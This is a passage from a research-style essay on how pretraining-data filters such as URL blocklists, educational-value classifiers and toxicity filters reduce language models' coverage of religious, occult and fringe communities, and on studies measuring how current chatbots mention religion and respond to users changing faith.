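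Other descriptions are ambiguous. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports blocking sites "included in the UT1 blocklist" without naming categories. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) is similarly vague about the UT1-based tags its developers used to remove pages from an existing web corpus.

In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) come closest to saying that they blocked sects and astrology. Their appendix describes a rule that rejects any site in any UT1 category, although their main text mentions only adult content. Taken literally, the rule would also reject banks, newspapers and recipe sites. The UT1 step removed just 0.26% of tokens, which seems low for a list with thousands of news and shopping sites, so they may have used only some of the categories.

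Fringe writers may lose more text to rules that have nothing to do with belief. When RefinedWeb's developers tested their chosen UT1 categories on 832 million pages, 6.04 million matched. They checked the addresses with more than 4,000 matches each and took harmless sites, including blogging platforms, off the list. A developer who skipped that check would lose every blog on those platforms, whatever its subject. RefinedWeb also leaves out all of Reddit so that other developers can add a separately prepared version without duplication. Reddit's occult and conspiracist forums are therefore missing unless someone adds them back.

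As a precaution about copyright, the Lucie team excluded web sites whose owners refused Common Crawl's crawler, and sites without a robots.txt file, which owners use to tell crawlers what they may collect. But someone who hand-built a site about dowsing may never have heard of the file, and their site would be excluded even though they never objected.

### Lists of unreliable news sites

UT1's fake news category could remove many more conspiracist pages than its sect list, but UT1's documentation describes the category only as "Site which provides fakenews". None of these corpora clearly applies the category. RefinedWeb left it out, and it is unclear whether the Japanese corpus, Lucie and FLUX use it, as with the sect list.

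*AutoPureData* (2024) proposes a system for cleaning web text before using it to update a model. The system looks up each site in a search engine and flags those that are not indexed, on the assumption that search engines do not index unreliable sites. That assumption is doubtful, since a search engine may not have found a new or little-linked site, while many well-known conspiracist sites are easy to find. The system also uses Llama 3 to flag "undesired content like religious content", which it lists alongside lotteries and scams. This is an unusually explicit rule against religion, but there is no sign that a major developer has adopted it.

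Without such a list, a quality classifier may let conspiracist news through. Gururangan and colleagues found that the reconstruction of GPT-3's classifier did not penalise unreliable news outlets, but did penalise opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you". A false story written in the style of a newspaper may therefore be more likely to stay in the corpus than a believer's own account of coming to accept it.

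### How an educational-value rating might treat these pages

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is more likely than most filters to treat occult, alternative and conspiracist pages differently because of their subject. A page needs about three points from Llama 3 to stay in the dataset, and in Penedo and colleagues' prompt the third is for text that "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The prompt has no separate criterion for truth. Nobody seems to have published scores for astrology or home-remedy pages, so how they fare has to be inferred.

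A lesson on drawing up a birth chart might be clear and orderly, define its terms and finish with exercises, which could earn it the first two points. It would probably miss the third because schools do not teach astrology. A page on how Babylonian astronomers divided the sky into the signs of the zodiac would have a much better chance, because schools do teach ancient history.

Scores for pages about home remedies are harder to predict. A page that explains why honey soothes a sore throat overlaps with school health lessons and might reach three points, though testimonials and links to a shop would lower its score. If a page claimed that a herb cures diabetes, Llama 3 would probably not rate it as suitable for a classroom.

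If this reasoning is right, the filter would tend to keep outsiders' descriptions of fringe beliefs and remove the believers' own writing, much as it seems to do with religion. But the small classifier that scores the full corpus could make this pattern less clear. Its training sample may have included few astrology pages, and it could misclassify a page full of planets and angles as astronomy.

DCLM's classifier was trained on chatbot instructions and forum explanations, not school curricula, so a page headed "What does Mercury retrograde mean?" could score quite well. Gowtham and colleagues use the same classifier but also accept pages that resemble the questions in nine benchmarks. One benchmark tests practical knowledge of everyday objects, so it might help a page on making a poultice but would do little for a horoscope.

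A direct test would be easy to run because the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers are public. Researchers could collect astrology and astronomy lessons of similar length and format, and compare the fraction of each that passes. They could do the same with home remedies and conventional first aid.

### The argument over false beliefs in training data

Some people would welcome the loss of these pages because they think filters are meant to remove false or harmful claims. The more training pages recommend bleach as a cure for autism, the more likely a model is to repeat that recommendation. During pretraining, the model can only compare the claim with other text, not test it. Developers already discard most of the web, so dangerous medical advice seems an obvious thing to leave out.

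Others argue that a model can discuss a belief only if its training data covered it. A parent who asks about "MMS" may mean "Miracle Mineral Solution", a bleach that its sellers promote as a medicine. A model trained on text that never uses the name in that sense may miss the danger. The details of a conspiracy theory also matter when a chatbot talks to a believer, who will often know them better than most sceptics do. In research that Stranisci and Hardmeier cite, models trained without toxic text became worse at recognising it, but it is unknown whether the same is true of false medical claims.

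The case for removing these pages depends largely on whether a model can learn that people hold a belief without repeating it as fact. Warnings and rebuttals in the corpus should help, because the model learns the objections along with the claim. Post-training can also teach it to correct the claim when a user brings it up. There is less reason to remove the original pages if these methods work reliably. But if they fail even occasionally, a developer might reasonably remove the pages to prevent some poisonings, even though the model would then learn less about the beliefs.

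*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of whether text about AI systems in the training data influences how a model behaves, gives some idea of what removing a subject would involve. The researchers used keywords to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI, accepting that they would also lose much unrelated text. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other pages from the corpus, and the resulting models had comparable scores on general benchmarks. A developer could perhaps remove astrology with as little effect on those scores. But such benchmarks would not show what the model no longer knew about astrology, and a keyword filter would remove histories and criticisms of it along with the horoscopes. The researchers considered their filter probably unsuitable for production models.

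The case for removal also varies with the belief, since many unusual beliefs do little harm and some are not factual claims at all.

| Page | Is it false? | Likely harm if a model repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach as a cure for autism | Yes | Poisoning |
| A claim that a real school shooting was staged | Yes | Harassment of bereaved families |
| A daily horoscope | No good evidence for its predictions | Usually little |
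| A herbal tea for better sleep | Depends on the herb | Little, unless it replaces treatment or interacts with a drug |
| A witch's account of a solstice ritual | Mostly not a factual claim | None obvious |

The argument from harm applies clearly to the first two pages and hardly at all to the last. Even so, the witch might not want the account in a training corpus. *AboutMe* notes that removal is not always bad, because some writers object to the use of their work on grounds of copyright or consent. An occult order that reserves its rites for initiates might well object too.

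URL blocklists and educational-value ratings don't separate harmful pages from unusual ones. Blocking a sect's website removes its hymns and history along with any dangerous medical advice. An educational-value classifier might reject both a page promoting bleach as a cure and a page describing a solstice ritual, because neither belongs in a school lesson.

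## Does a model trained on filtered text understand these communities less well?

Filtering probably makes a model worse at predicting these communities' writing, which is one part of understanding them. Models trained on text chosen by a strict quality classifier predict ordinary web writing less well than models trained on a random sample of it, and much of what religious, rural and fringe communities publish is ordinary web writing. But no published experiment appears to measure this loss for any of these communities separately, and a model that predicts a community's prose poorly can still state many facts about it correctly. To show that a filter caused a gap, researchers have to train models on differently filtered text and keep everything else the same.

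### Fit to ordinary web text

Wettig and colleagues did this with the two classifiers that raise religion's share of the corpus, FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. One model used a random sample of the cleaned corpus, and two used the highest-scoring pages, one for each classifier. For two more, the team matched the proportions of topics and formats in each classifier's selection but drew pages at random within each topic and format. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out web text that no quality classifier had selected, and its average score on nine benchmarks.

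| Training text | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 12.1 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topics and formats, random pages | 12.9 | 53.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu's selection | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| DCLM's topics and formats, random pages | 12.5 | 52.8 |
| DCLM's selection | 14.0 | 55.1 |

At a perplexity of 12.1, the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 8.3% on average, compared with about 6.8% at a perplexity of 14.7.

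FineWeb-Edu's selection raised perplexity by 2.6 points, but copying only its mixture of topics and formats raised it by 0.8. The other 1.8 points, about 70% of the increase, came from the classifier's choice of pages within each topic and format. For DCLM, that proportion was about 80%. A classifier can therefore give religion a larger share of the corpus and still leave the model worse at predicting religious pages in general, because the religious pages it keeps are unlike the ones it discards. WebOrganizer's categories are broad, so choosing pages within a topic could include a shift from tarot to church history.

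Copying FineWeb-Edu's mixture of categories gave 84% of its gain in average benchmark score. The choice of pages within categories, which accounted for most of the harm to perplexity, therefore contributed little to the gain. For DCLM, copying the mixture gave only 35% of the gain, and the choice of individual pages mattered more.

Average scores can also hide losses on individual tests. FineWeb-Edu's selection raised the score on the easier set of ARC science questions from 62.2 to 71.9, but three of the nine scores fell: HellaSwag (57.5 to 56.0); PIQA, a test of practical know-how (71.3 to 69.9); and Social IQa, which asks how people feel and behave in everyday situations (49.9 to 47.9). These drops are small, but they fit what one would expect if a model learns about daily life more from blogs and forums than from educational pages. DCLM's selection, which keeps more blogs and forums,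 lowered only the PIQA score.

The perplexity figures are limited evidence for two reasons. The held-out text resembles the random draw, so any selection would put a model at a disadvantage on it. It also includes advertisements and product lists, which a model can predict badly without harming anyone. Wettig and colleagues report one figure for all the text, but each page in their corpus has a topic and a format label, so someone could calculate perplexity for religious blogs alone.

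### Why the fit gets worse

A standard formula explains how selection affects prediction. Nait Saada and colleagues apply it to reference sets, but it works for any kind of text. If a model has learned its training corpus perfectly, then

average loss on a community's text = *H*(community) + KL(community ‖ corpus).

The first term, entropy, measures how unpredictable the community's writing is even to someone who knows it perfectly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error from having learned a different distribution. Filtering can increase the second term but cannot change the first.

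Suppose members of a church complete the phrase "we gathered for" with "worship" half the time and "fellowship" the other half. A model that has learned this has a perplexity of 2 on that word. Now suppose a filter keeps mostly histories and reference articles, in which the phrase ends with "worship" 90% of the time and "fellowship" 10%. A model trained on those pages has a perplexity of 1/√(0.9 × 0.1), or about 3.3, on the members' own writing. Adding more histories would not lower this perplexity, however much they raised religion's share of the training text.

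Nait Saada and colleagues found this kind of loss even within KnowledgePile, a collection they had used as an example of good text. They sorted its documents into ten groups by classifier score and tested 350-million-parameter models trained on increasingly strict selections of web pages. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth but sharply worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. Low-scoring documents in such a collection most resemble the ordinary web, so the result suggests that strict filtering could make models worse at predicting a well-written but homely parish history as well as a parish blog.

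### Fringe forums

The best public test of how well models fit fringe forums is *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 546 kinds of English text and code. The team trained six 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the corpus: C4, the English part of its multilingual successor mC4, RefinedWeb, The Pile, RedPajama or Dolma. The first three consist entirely of filtered Common Crawl pages, and the others add sources such as books, academic papers and code.

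The benchmark includes posts from nine "manosphere" forums (which share a masculinist ideology), from Gab (a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right) and from 4chan's politics board. Conspiracy theories are common on the last two, but none is a forum for occultists or alternative healers. Magnusson and colleagues show results for these sources only in charts and leave them out of the overall comparison. They also warn against comparing one forum with another, because Gab's short posts give a model little context and so have high perplexity, while long 4chan threads have low perplexity.

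Comparing the models on the same forum avoids that problem. Magnusson and colleagues ranked the six models by their fit to each source and correlated each ranking with the models' results on eight benchmarks. All eight correlations are the same for 4chan, for the manosphere forums and for a sample of Dolma's own mixture of web pages, books, papers, code and Reddit posts, so the models almost certainly rank in the same order on all three. This suggests that training corpora that help a model fit varied text in general also help it fit these forums.

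Filters can leave much larger gaps than those in the WebOrganizer experiment. The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of scientific papers and 14 on another. The first collection keeps the papers' LaTeX code, which is full of curly brackets, and C4's rules discard every page that contains one. The model had evidently learned plenty of academic English but had been trained on almost no LaTeX. A text's form can therefore make perplexity very high even when its subject is familiar. A liturgy with unusual layout and abbreviations might be hard for a model in the same way.

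More training does not always close such gaps. Between roughly 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, the C4 model got worse on 65 kinds of text and the mC4 model on 43. The mC4 model got worse on discussions of dating and sexuality, for example, and Magnusson and colleagues suggest that its content filter had blocked words common in them. If a word list removes a community's vocabulary, training on more text filtered with the same list may make the model fit that community less well.

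### Question answering

How closely a model fits a text is only one measure of how well it understands it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether filters change how well models answer questions. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 (without its word blocklist) and The Pile, trained each further on the task, and compared their answers to sets of questions from different fields. The quality classifier, taken from Google's PaLM model, was trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity classifier was Perspective.

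The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on the paper's full version of C4. The averages include one more group of questions, which tests whether models handle small changes in wording.

| Filter | Text kept | Wikipedia | Web | Books | Biomedical | Academic | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, mild | 91% | +1.2 | +0.7 | −2.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +4.7 | +2.5 |
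| Quality, strict | 46% | −1.2 | +0.8 | −6.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Toxicity, mild | 98% | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −3.8 | −4.4 | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −2.7 |

Quality filtering improved performance on average, even though it left less text to learn from. The classifier rated books highly and biomedical papers poorly, yet performance fell most on questions about books and rose on biomedical questions. A classifier's scores for pages about religion or herbal medicine therefore do not show whether a model trained on the filtered text will know more or less about those subjects. None of the question groups covers religion, farming or alternative belief.

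Toxicity filtering lowered most scores and made models worse at recognising toxic text, although they produced less of it. The models trained on a corpus without its least toxic pages recognised toxicity best. One of the tests was ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 groups, including Muslims and Jews.

A second set of experiments shows why removing a source may do little to reduce a model's knowledge of its subject. Longpre and colleagues left out one part of The Pile at a time. Removing PubMed's biomedical papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%. Removing the other academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2%, while removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9%. They suggest that the models could also learn academic material from web pages and books, which cover many topics. Similarly, a model trained without Christian websites could still learn about Christianity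 from novels, histories and newspapers, but filtering out the only website of a faith with 2,000 members could remove most of what the model would learn about it.

### Text by and about minorities

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues measured how toxicity filtering affects a model's fit to text about different groups. They used Perspective to score the pages of C4, which had already passed the word blocklist, removed those that scored as too toxic, and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the rest. Their strictest filter kept 22% of pages. It raised perplexity by about 19% on the least toxic test pages and made it about two and a half times as high on the most toxic.

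Filtering worsened predictions more for text about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted it better than text about European Americans. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted poorly, than for tweets in white-aligned English. The main results do not cover religion.

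Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) included two religious groups in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, but only in a pooled figure. They collected 1,000 harmless tweets that contained at least one of 26 words. Four of the words were "Jew", "Jews", "Muslim" and "Muslims", and others included "gay", "Mexican" and "Arab". With one method of detoxification, perplexity on these tweets rose to 4.3 times its former level, compared with 2.1 times for harmless tweets in white-aligned English. The pooled figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the tweets about Jews or Muslims.

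That study also tested changes to an already trained model, GPT-2, rather than a pretraining filter. Xu and colleagues either trained the model further on harmless comments or used a toxicity classifier to steer its output. The cause they propose, toxicity classifiers' bias against minorities' names, would apply to pretraining filters too.

Perplexity can also miss serious harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most

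−ln(ε) / *n*.

If a chatbot's filter rejects 99 of every 100 drafts that mention Islam, ε is 0.01. On a passage of 100 tokens, the loss then rises by at most 0.046, and perplexity by less than 5%. The chatbot would almost never mention Islam, but an audit based on perplexity would barely detect the problem. Something like this may have happened with Microsoft's chatbot Zo. Xu and colleagues cite a 2018 news report that Zo could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Filters on training data do not follow this formula exactly, but Welbl and colleagues think the same caution applies to them. A small gap in perplexity is only weak evidence that there is no problem, though a large gap is good evidence of one.

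### Keeping toxic text in the corpus

If filtering out abuse makes a model worse at recognising it, a developer might keep some in the training data and deal with the model's behaviour later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the same amount of C4 text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic statements, and a moderate amount also raised MMLU scores.

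Before post-training or other corrections, the models trained with 4chan data produced more toxic text, but those corrections worked better on them. The figures below are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
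| Weak steering of the model's internal state | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Under steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% and then shrank. The models were small and had little training, so the best proportion for a large model could be quite different.

Li and colleagues explain the result with a toy model that had to represent 12 patterns in a space of only four dimensions. The patterns had to share directions in that space, so the model could not adjust one without disturbing others. They measured a pattern's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other,

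entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is the direction, of length 1, that stands for a pattern. A value of 0 means that the pattern has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it coincides with another. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and it fell towards the average as the team added examples.

The same mechanism could make a model confuse small communities with larger ones. A model trained on few pages by Druze or Mandaean writers might represent their beliefs mostly as variants of Islam or Christianity, and wrongly attribute details of those religions to them. Nobody seems to have tested this. The 4chan experiment also does not settle whether keeping false medical claims in the training data would help a model reject them, and Li and colleagues suggest that other kinds of unwanted text need their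 own experiments.

### Whether removed knowledge stays missing

Several recent projects show that filtering training text can make a model ignorant of a subject. They did this on purpose, mostly to keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, compares models trained with and without text on a sensitive area of biology. The filtered models scored lower on multiple-choice tests, and extra practice with the format made little difference, so they evidently lacked the knowledge itself.

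Keeping a model from learning a subject takes far more thorough filtering than a quality classifier does by accident. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which removes biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the stricter of two filters also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science, because articles in those categories contain so much biology. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to remove medicine while keeping biology, and reports that models can learn from short passages inside documents about something else. A model could likewise learn about Ramadan from recipes, school calendars and football reports, even if a filter had discarded every page that a mosque published.

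Knowledge removed by filtering generally stays missing unless the model is trained further on the subject. A religious organisation with enough of its own writing could therefore restore some of it in a model whose weights are public. Further training is not a complete remedy, however. Longpre and colleagues found that when the pretraining text and the test material came from different periods, models still scored lower even after further training on text from the same period as the test.

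### How scale changes the picture

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and they learned from a small fraction of the text used to train commercial models. A model generally learns a subject better when it sees more pages about it, so the number of pages matters as well as their share of the training text. Suppose a small faith accounts for one token in 100,000 on the web, and a quality classifier keeps its text at half the average rate. The table counts a book as 100,000 tokens.

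| Training corpus | Size | Faith's share | Faith's tokens | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small unfiltered experiment | 29 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 290,000 | 3 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 150 million | 1,500 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 6.5 million | 65 |

The filter removed nearly 96% of the faith's text and halved its share of the dataset. Yet FineWeb-Edu would still give a model over 20 times as much text about the faith as the small model trained on unfiltered text had. The larger model could probably describe the main doctrines well, but it might lack anything recorded on only a few pages.

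A simple calculation shows the difference. If *k* pages state a fact and a filter keeps each page with probability *r*, then

chance that at least one page survives = 1 − (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 25% of religious text in the WebOrganizer experiment. At that rate, a fact on 20 pages has a 99.7% chance of surviving, a fact on five pages has a 76% chance, and a fact on one page has a 25% chance. A fact usually has to appear more than once in the training data for a model to recall it reliably, so the odds that a model learns a rare fact are worse than these figures. They are even worse if all the pages are of the same kind. If the only five accounts of a village's harvest blessing are in parish newsletters, a filter that gives newsletters low scores may well remove all five.

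Larger models predict text better overall, but differences between communities remain. Magnusson and colleagues compared models of about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same family. The larger model predicted every kind of text better, but its gains on some were about twice those on others. It was also worse than the smaller model at predicting certain words and word pieces, which made up 8.5% of the vocabulary in a sample of popular websites and 32.1% in tweets in African American and white-aligned English.

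Filtering may also do more harm at larger scales. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that large models with enough training do best with no filter, and that they benefit from text labeled low quality. The experiments apply to developers with plenty of computing power but limited text, as is increasingly the case for the largest companies. Their models could learn things from discarded sermons and forum posts that a small model has no room to store.

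### Tests of religious knowledge

The world religions section of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, is too short to reliably show a difference of 4 points between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. That is the gap in the overall MMLU scores that Wettig and colleagues report, which were 30.3 for the model trained on a random draw of text and 34.3 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, on questions where guessing would earn 25. They don't report scores for the religion section. It has about 170 questions, so each model's score on it would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way at this level.

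Today's leading models answer the great majority of MMLU questions correctly, so the benchmark's world religions section cannot distinguish between them. The section also contains little about small traditions. Current scores that compare large and small religions on equally difficult questions are hard to find. Without them, it is uncertain whether a leading model that can explain the doctrine of the Trinity in detail is less reliable on the beliefs of the Yazidis or the Old Order Mennonites.

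Such a test would also need questions written by members of each tradition. A model can learn the Five Pillars of Islam or the date of the Council of Nicaea from an encyclopaedia, so a filter that favours reference works might well raise its score on questions about such facts. Members could instead ask what a Pentecostal means by feeling "convicted", or what a guest should bring to a Sikh family's home after a funeral. A model is more likely to learn those answers from blogs and forum posts than from reference works.

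## Do current models serve religious users fairly, and is filtering the reason if not?

Current models rarely mention religion unless a user brings it up, and they encourage some changes of faith more than others when users ask about them. Rarely raising religion is not clearly unfair, since many people may not want unsolicited religious advice. The uneven treatment of different faiths is harder to defend. Nobody has shown that quality filtering causes either pattern, and the little evidence available suggests that post-training is the more likely cause.

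These habits could affect many people. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of about 70 million requests about religion each week. From September 2025 to September 2026, about 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. The people who sent those requests raised the subject themselves, but someone who asks how to cope with a death or a failing marriage may be just as religious without mentioning it.

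### How often models mention religion

In May 2026 the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI) released a set of tests called AllFaith. The consortium's members come from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. In the first of the two main studies, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other and how to save a marriage after infidelity. None of the questions mentions religion. The team gave the models no other instructions and no information about the user.

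Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded every answer from 0 (no religion at all) to 4 (mostly religious). Wingate and colleagues gave full credit for any grade of 1 or more, so a passing reference to prayer or a rabbi counted as much as a mostly religious answer. Even so, only 8.4% of answers earned credit on average, or about 13 of the 150. Most models were near 10%, and Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often than the rest.

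The rule was generous, but the grading sometimes wasn't. GPT-5.4 advised a user who had made many mistakes in the past year to sort them, apologise where possible and, if the shame was overwhelming, talk to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. The paper gives this as an example of an answer with no religion in it. A reader could easily take a spiritual advisor for a religious leader, and if the grader often missed such hints, the true rate is somewhat higher than 8.4%.

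Another example is the question "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered about 13.8 billion years and listed the evidence. Wingate and colleagues note that the answer left out creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and belief. It scored zero, the same as an answer about guilt that never mentions repentance, but few people would call the answer about the universe's age unfair to religious users.

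The paper is also inconsistent about which topics lead models to leave religion out. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. The results section lists grief among the themes where models mentioned religion most, but the discussion lists it among those where they mentioned it least. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives rates of 16% for grief and 5% for personal ethics, which fits the results section, though its figures may not match the paper's exactly because it describes results for 14 models and the paper covers 27. Until the consortium resolves the inconsistency, the low overall rate is much safer to cite than the contrast between abstract and practical questions.

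### What the survey measured

Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 American adults to judge whether 8.4% is too low. For each of ten questions, respondents rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("maybe") and varied little by topic. Ratings were higher among more religious respondents, but non-religious respondents also gave moderate ones.

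People who expect religion in an answer may not want it from a chatbot. The survey covered questions that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", rather than questions put to a chatbot. Someone might well expect a neighbour to mention God at a funeral and still prefer software not to. The survey's examples of religious ideas also included "moral laws", which a respondent with no religion might expect in any answer about right and wrong.

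An average rating of "maybe" also doesn't translate into a rate at which models should mention religion, and Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales are not directly comparable. They therefore also checked whether models mention religion more on the questions where people expect it more, and found a correlation of only 0.257. But people's ratings were nearly the same across topics, so the models had little variation to match.

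A better baseline would be how often the 1,125 respondents would mention religion if they answered the questions themselves. Comparing that with how often models mention it would show how far models differ from people. A second survey could ask religious and non-religious users whether they would rather receive an answer with or without a sentence about clergy or prayer.

### Where the 150 questions came from

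The choice of questions lowered the rate. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Wingate and colleagues used language models to search about 1.2 million candidate questions for those whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion. A review by hand left 205, and religious contributors supplied another 138. From these 343, they kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between what people expected and what models did.

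| Source | Among the 343 | Among the final 150 |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 205 | 109 |
| Latter-day Saint materials | 60 | 26 |
| Protestant (Baylor) | 24 | 7 |
| Jewish | 28 | 5 |
| Catholic (Notre Dame) | 26 | 3 |

Selecting questions for mismatch is a sensible way to build a test that future models can improve on, but it makes the average a poor estimate of how models usually behave. If models had mentioned religion in 30% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, for example, the rate for all 343 would be about 21%, two and a half times the published figure. Only 32 or 33 people rated each question, so some questions will also have made the final list by chance, because their raters happened to be unusually devout.

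No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation appears among the contributors, although OpenAI's figures suggest that Islam is the religion ChatGPT's users ask about most. The Latter-day Saint share reflects the project's origins. The host of an interview with Wingate, published by Sinai and Synapses, said the idea came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which is affiliated with Brigham Young University. One of the church's apostles gave the keynote at the Athens summit where the consortium announced its results.

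None of this makes the counts wrong, and the paper is more cautious than its publicity. BYU headlined its announcement with the claim that all major models "ignore faith". In the paper, Wingate and colleagues say they do not interpret the results as evidence of anti-religious bias, and they describe the aim as better judgement about when religion is relevant, not more religion in every answer.

The results also predate the latest models. The newest ones in the study were from spring 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When the interviewer asked a couple of months later whether the scores had changed, Wingate had not yet rerun the test.

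### Advice on changing faith

The consortium's second main study compares each model's answers with one another, so it doesn't need a survey to establish what a fair answer would be. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user tell a model that they had belonged to one faith all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted its thoughts. They tested every change between 14 categories, including atheism and agnosticism, in both directions, which gave 14 × 13 = 182 requests for each of 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On a sample of 28 responses, its scores were within a point of the human consensus in 88% of comparisons.

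For each faith, the team calculated

directional preference = average score for joining − average score for leaving.

Every model treated some faiths differently from others. On average, the models' preferences were highest for the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and lowest for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude models tended to discourage changes of faith, while the others tended to encourage them. Israelsen and colleagues regard either stance as defensible, and a model could discourage or welcome all changes and still have a preference of zero for every faith.

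The paper gives some differences as odds relative to Catholicism. The percentages in brackets show what those odds would mean if models encouraged half of the people joining or leaving the Catholic Church.

| | Odds of encouraging someone to join | Odds of encouraging someone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 67% lower (25% instead of 50%) | 58% higher (61% instead of 50%) |
| Atheism | 17% lower (45%) | 103% higher (67%) |

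Atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses rank close together for different reasons. Models tended to support people becoming atheists, and to support people leaving atheism even more. They discouraged people from joining Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave.

The preferences are relative. Each of the 182 scores counts once towards joining one faith and once towards leaving another, so the 14 preferences must add up to zero. If Jehovah's Witnesses had a preference of −2.6, the other 13 faiths would average +0.2 even if a model's responses about them were not especially favourable. Part of the apparent favour towards Catholics or Sikhs could therefore depend on which other faiths were included. Israelsen and colleagues report that the overall pattern persisted when they varied the set of faiths, which reduces this concern.

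The averages also hide large differences between models, so a user's experience will depend on which chatbot they use. Buddhism's average is near zero only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that Grok and Anthropic's models disfavoured the Bahá'í faith, one of the three that did best on average.

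Treating religions differently can be fair. When a Protestant considered becoming a Jehovah's Witness, GPT-5.4 warned of pressure to conform and of members shunning those who leave. Those risks are real, and a thoughtful friend might mention them. A model would also have reason to be less encouraging about joining a religion that does not seek converts. Israelsen and colleagues allow for such reasons in the paper, but Wingate, in the interview, called the unevenness a bias that developers should remove. Comparing faiths that make similar demands on members could test that view. If models warned about shunning by Jehovah's Witnesses but not by a stricter, better-liked group, the risks of membership could not explain the difference.

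### What happens when the user names a faith

Two evaluations by Christian organisations suggest that models can give much more religious answers than they give by default. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for Évangile 21, the French-language arm of the evangelical Gospel Coalition, and the Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics. They asked ethical questions, such as whether adultery is wrong if one's spouse fully consents, with and without the words "in Christianity". The average score for agreement with Christian ethics was 2.3 out of 5 without those words and 3.9 with them. The models also did very well on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, better than people.

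Graham and Noble do not expect a secular company's model to give Christian answers by default. They found that most models do not encourage users to go to church unless asked, a complaint closer to the AllFaith team's. Models therefore serve believers who know to mention their faith much better than those who don't, and Graham and Noble call prompt-writing an urgent skill for users.

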